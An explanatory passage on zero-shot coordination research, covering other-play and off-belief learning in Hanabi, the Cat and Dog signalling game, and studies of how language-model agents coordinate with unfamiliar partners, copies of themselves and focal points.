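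Hu and his co-authors also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours or numbers. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles their labels. Self-play agents averaged 24.0 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. Other-play raised the average with separately trained agents to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable.

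Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an agent of this last kind and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with separately trained agents of the same design, so a high score with similar agents doesn't guarantee a high score with people.

#### What other-play misses

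Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One Hanabi agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that rule, so training doesn't discourage it, but a stranger couldn't guess it.

Ties also cause problems for other-play. Suppose two agents score 0.9 if they both pull one particular lever, and 1.8 if they match on either of two other, identical levers. Choosing one of the identical pair also scores 0.9 on average, because two agents who do that match half the time. Other-play may therefore settle on either plan, and agents with different plans never match. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that ties like this prevent other-play from being the best possible method when agents share no labels. A tie-breaking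 rule fixes this, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that formalizing it this way misses its purpose.

### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game that shows when a private code is worth the risk. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely. Bob is behind a wall and can see only a light bulb that Alice controls. They share all payoffs.

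| Alice | Bob | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall, which costs 5 | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

The light could mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse. Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he reads the light as Alice intended with probability *q*. Signalling is then worth

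10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

This is more than the sure 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. If the two codes are equally likely, *q* is one half and the average payoff from signalling is zero.

Alice has to be even more confident if Bob sometimes declines to guess. If he guesses 80% of the time, *q* must be above about 0.81. If he guesses less than about 47% of the time, signalling is worse than removing the wall, even if they are certain to share a code.

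Once Alice has signalled, the sure 5 is gone, so Bob can be less cautious. Guessing beats the 0.5 he gets for declining if he is more than 52.5% confident in his reading of the signal. He may reason that Alice wouldn't have signalled unless she thought the meaning was obvious. He may well be right, but he still wouldn't know which meaning she found obvious.

### Reading only what a move shows

*Off-belief learning* prevents this kind of inference. An agent treats its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects sensible play from now on. Training works as follows:

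1. The agent takes what it has observed and imagines a hidden situation that fits. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green still shows that it is green, but the partner's decision to give that hint reveals nothing more.
2. The agent tries a move in this imagined situation, and the program simulates the partner's reply using the strategy the agents have learned so far.
3. The program uses the resulting reward, plus an estimate of later rewards, to update the value of the move.
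4. It repeats this until the strategy stops changing.

In Cat and Dog, when Bob sees the light, he assumes that Alice set it at random, so both animals remain equally likely. Guessing is therefore worth 0 to him, and he declines to guess and takes 0.5 instead. Alice foresees this, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her. Ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5, so she removes the wall.

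A level-1 player wouldn't find this solution. She expects Bob to act at random even after he sees the animal too, so she expects removing the wall to lose almost 5 points on average and ends the game for 1 point instead. Other-play does reach the guaranteed 5 points, because swapping the two animals is a symmetry and any code would fail half the time.

When Hu and colleagues paired ten separately trained self-play agents, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10. Pairings of agents trained with off-belief learning scored 5. The paper proves that agents that start from the same assumption about past moves, and use the same training settings, will in theory all learn the same strategy. The agents' designers don't have to list any symmetries. But if the players choose at once instead of taking turns, the designers must also agree on an order in which to treat the players' moves.

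#### Adding meaning one level at a time

When a partner is sensible, an agent that ignores everything the partner's choices imply loses useful information. Training can therefore continue in levels. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that level 1 takes moves literally and each later level may read more into them. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on. For example, if a partner avoids a move that looks useful, a level-2 agent can infer that the partner knows something against it.

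The table shows average Hanabi scores from the 2021 paper.

| Training | With itself | With a separately trained partner | With a program that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The self-play agents came from an earlier study and had different designs, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Still, even an agent that uses no conventions can score nearly 21 out of 25. By level 4, agents had regained the points they lost by taking everything literally, both with unfamiliar partners and with copies of themselves.

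The last column is only a stand-in for real people, who also adapt to each other during a game. Off-belief learning can't adapt this way, because it ignores any convention that forms during play.

### Language models in Cat and Dog

Language models read a description in words, whereas other-play assumes that agents start without labels. Words like "cat", "dog", "on" and "off" carry associations that two models might share. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether these associations help. They told the models how the pairing worked and asked them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners.

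Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that neither code had a real advantage. It considered removing the wall, but decided to try for 10 and used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed "dog". Some models, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information.

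The researchers also had models write programs for both roles before the game. The table shows the average scores.

| Model that wrote the program | Same program in both roles | Two programs by this model | This model's program with another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
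| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its differences may be partly chance. Even so, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each seem to have had their own stable code, which failed with other models. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb means "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so a lit bulb means "dog". Alphabetical order would not be a safe rule either, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

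### Why the same models can look good at focal points

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Respondents had to pick any answer, guess what someone else would choose, or try to choose the same answer as someone else. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1.

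When the task was simply to pick, the models in the main analysis agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead shrank when the task was to guess or to match. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. The picking result is weak evidence about forecasting, since models that happen to give similar answers will agree without predicting anyone.

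The difference between the tasks explains much of the contrast with Cat and Dog. In the multiple-choice questions, a mismatch carries no penalty and there is no safe alternative, so an agent may as well give its best guess. A pair that agrees 70% of the time would do well there. In Cat and Dog, signalling with a 70% chance of sharing a code has an expected payoff of 4, which is less than the guaranteed 5. A model therefore has to judge how likely agreement is, as well as find the most likely option.

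The models' weakness on the Nottingham questions seems to be cultural. People often converged on answers with cultural or personal meaning, while models relied more on the order of the options or chose one that was central in some way. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement with one another to the human level or above. Asking for the option that stands out most to humans had little effect. These scores measure agreement among models, so they don't show that a model would match a person.

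Different kinds of focal point can also compete. Hayler and colleagues gave models a set of levers in which one was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever. Each choice is sensible, but the two models would fail to coordinate with each other.

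### Playing against a copy

An agent that knows its partner is a copy of itself might predict the partner's choice by asking what it would do itself. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play once without communicating. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and a score of 0 matches the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, usually one in which players choose at random.

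In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the smaller models made only partial gains, and several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. We would expect this from copies, because two players who follow the same fixed rule get the best result in a matching game and the worst in a game that requires them to differ. The two larger models did much better when the players had to differ, but the paper doesn't establish how they broke the tie.

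Knowing that the partner was a copy did not help in Cat and Dog. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this, it removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the light on regardless of the animal. The players' roles may explain the difference from matching games. In a matching game, both copies face much the same problem, so they can agree without a stable idea of what is natural. In Cat and Dog, one copy has to choose a code and the other has to read it, so the model's answers to two different questions must be consistent. GPT-5.2 acted as if its answers would be consistent, but they weren't.

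#### Teams and shared resources

Sinishaw and her co-authors also tested two teams of two or three copies each, and most models did poorly. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best, scored only 0.13 in the team coordination game with two actions, and −0.12 with three. With more teammates and actions, an agent has to consider many more ways the others' choices could split.

The researchers tested Gemini and GPT only in pairs because of the cost. The team results come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that the best models fail in teams. The team game was also different, since it rewarded the two teams for dividing their choices in similar proportions.

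Similar reasoning is a particular problem when agents share a scarce resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four models repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. Requests exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, though other conditions also differed. If three agents share one unit and each requests it at random a third of the time, requests exceed capacity in only 26% of rounds. To follow this rule, the agents need to know only the capacity and the size of the group.

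That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were instructed to maximise their own payoff rather than avoid overload. Under the payoffs Mori and Johnson used, each agent in the symmetric equilibrium for three agents and one unit makes a request half the time, so demand exceeds capacity in half the rounds. The smaller models were not far from that.

### More capable models and more reasoning

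A model that reasons more might notice that both codes in Cat and Dog are equally good, or it might find more arguments for the one it prefers. Both seem to happen. The table shows how often three recent models, playing Alice, removed the wall at different reasoning-effort settings.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
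| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. It hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models were more likely to imagine a shared convention when they reasoned longer.

General capability did not reliably predict which models would remove the wall either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The small model Qwen3-14B nearly always removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled. In a small rerun with four models, two of them newer than those in the first experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in every game it played as Alice, so it must have removed the wall each time. The average across the 16 pairings was 3.3, but this is a rough figure because each pairing played only five games.

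More reasoning didn't clearly help with focal points either. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on a list the researchers had shuffled. Here and in Cat and Dog, a model can reason at length without gaining any new evidence about its partner.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

Designers who can't agree on a code for every game can still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a *coordination-friendly definition* and put it into each model's prompt. Their handwritten version instructs each model to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To detect such actions, the model checks whether an equivalent code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether two similar players could swap roles.

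This worked very well in Cat and Dog, where all 16 pairings in the small rerun scored 5. Examples of good coordination in other games helped much less reliably. Programs by different models also improved, from an average of −0.5 to 4.5.

In this game, the advice works even if only one player follows it. If Alice follows it, she removes the wall, and Bob can see the animal and name it without advice. If only Bob follows it, he declines to guess when Alice signals, and they get 0.5 instead of risking −10.

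The researchers also had a language model write the advice and improve it using test scores from two games. The resulting version is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and recommends actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this version than with the handwritten one, but neither improved scores in a small form of Hanabi.

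The advice can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, players can establish a code early and use it in later rounds. Without the advice, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 95.8 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 82.7. With it, both kinds of pair had fewer very bad games but averaged exactly 50, because they chose the safe 5 in every round.

The advice also discouraged a convention that the models did share. In a simple card game, players could take a safe 8 or use one of two equally good codes worth 10. Without the advice, programs by different models nearly all matched letters to numbers in the usual order, so they averaged 9.5. With the advice, they averaged 7.1.

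If agents get nothing for a mismatch in that game, using a code is worthwhile when the chance that they share it is above 80%. Advice that included this threshold could avoid the loss, but agents would then need to estimate that chance, which means forecasting how their partner will read the signal.
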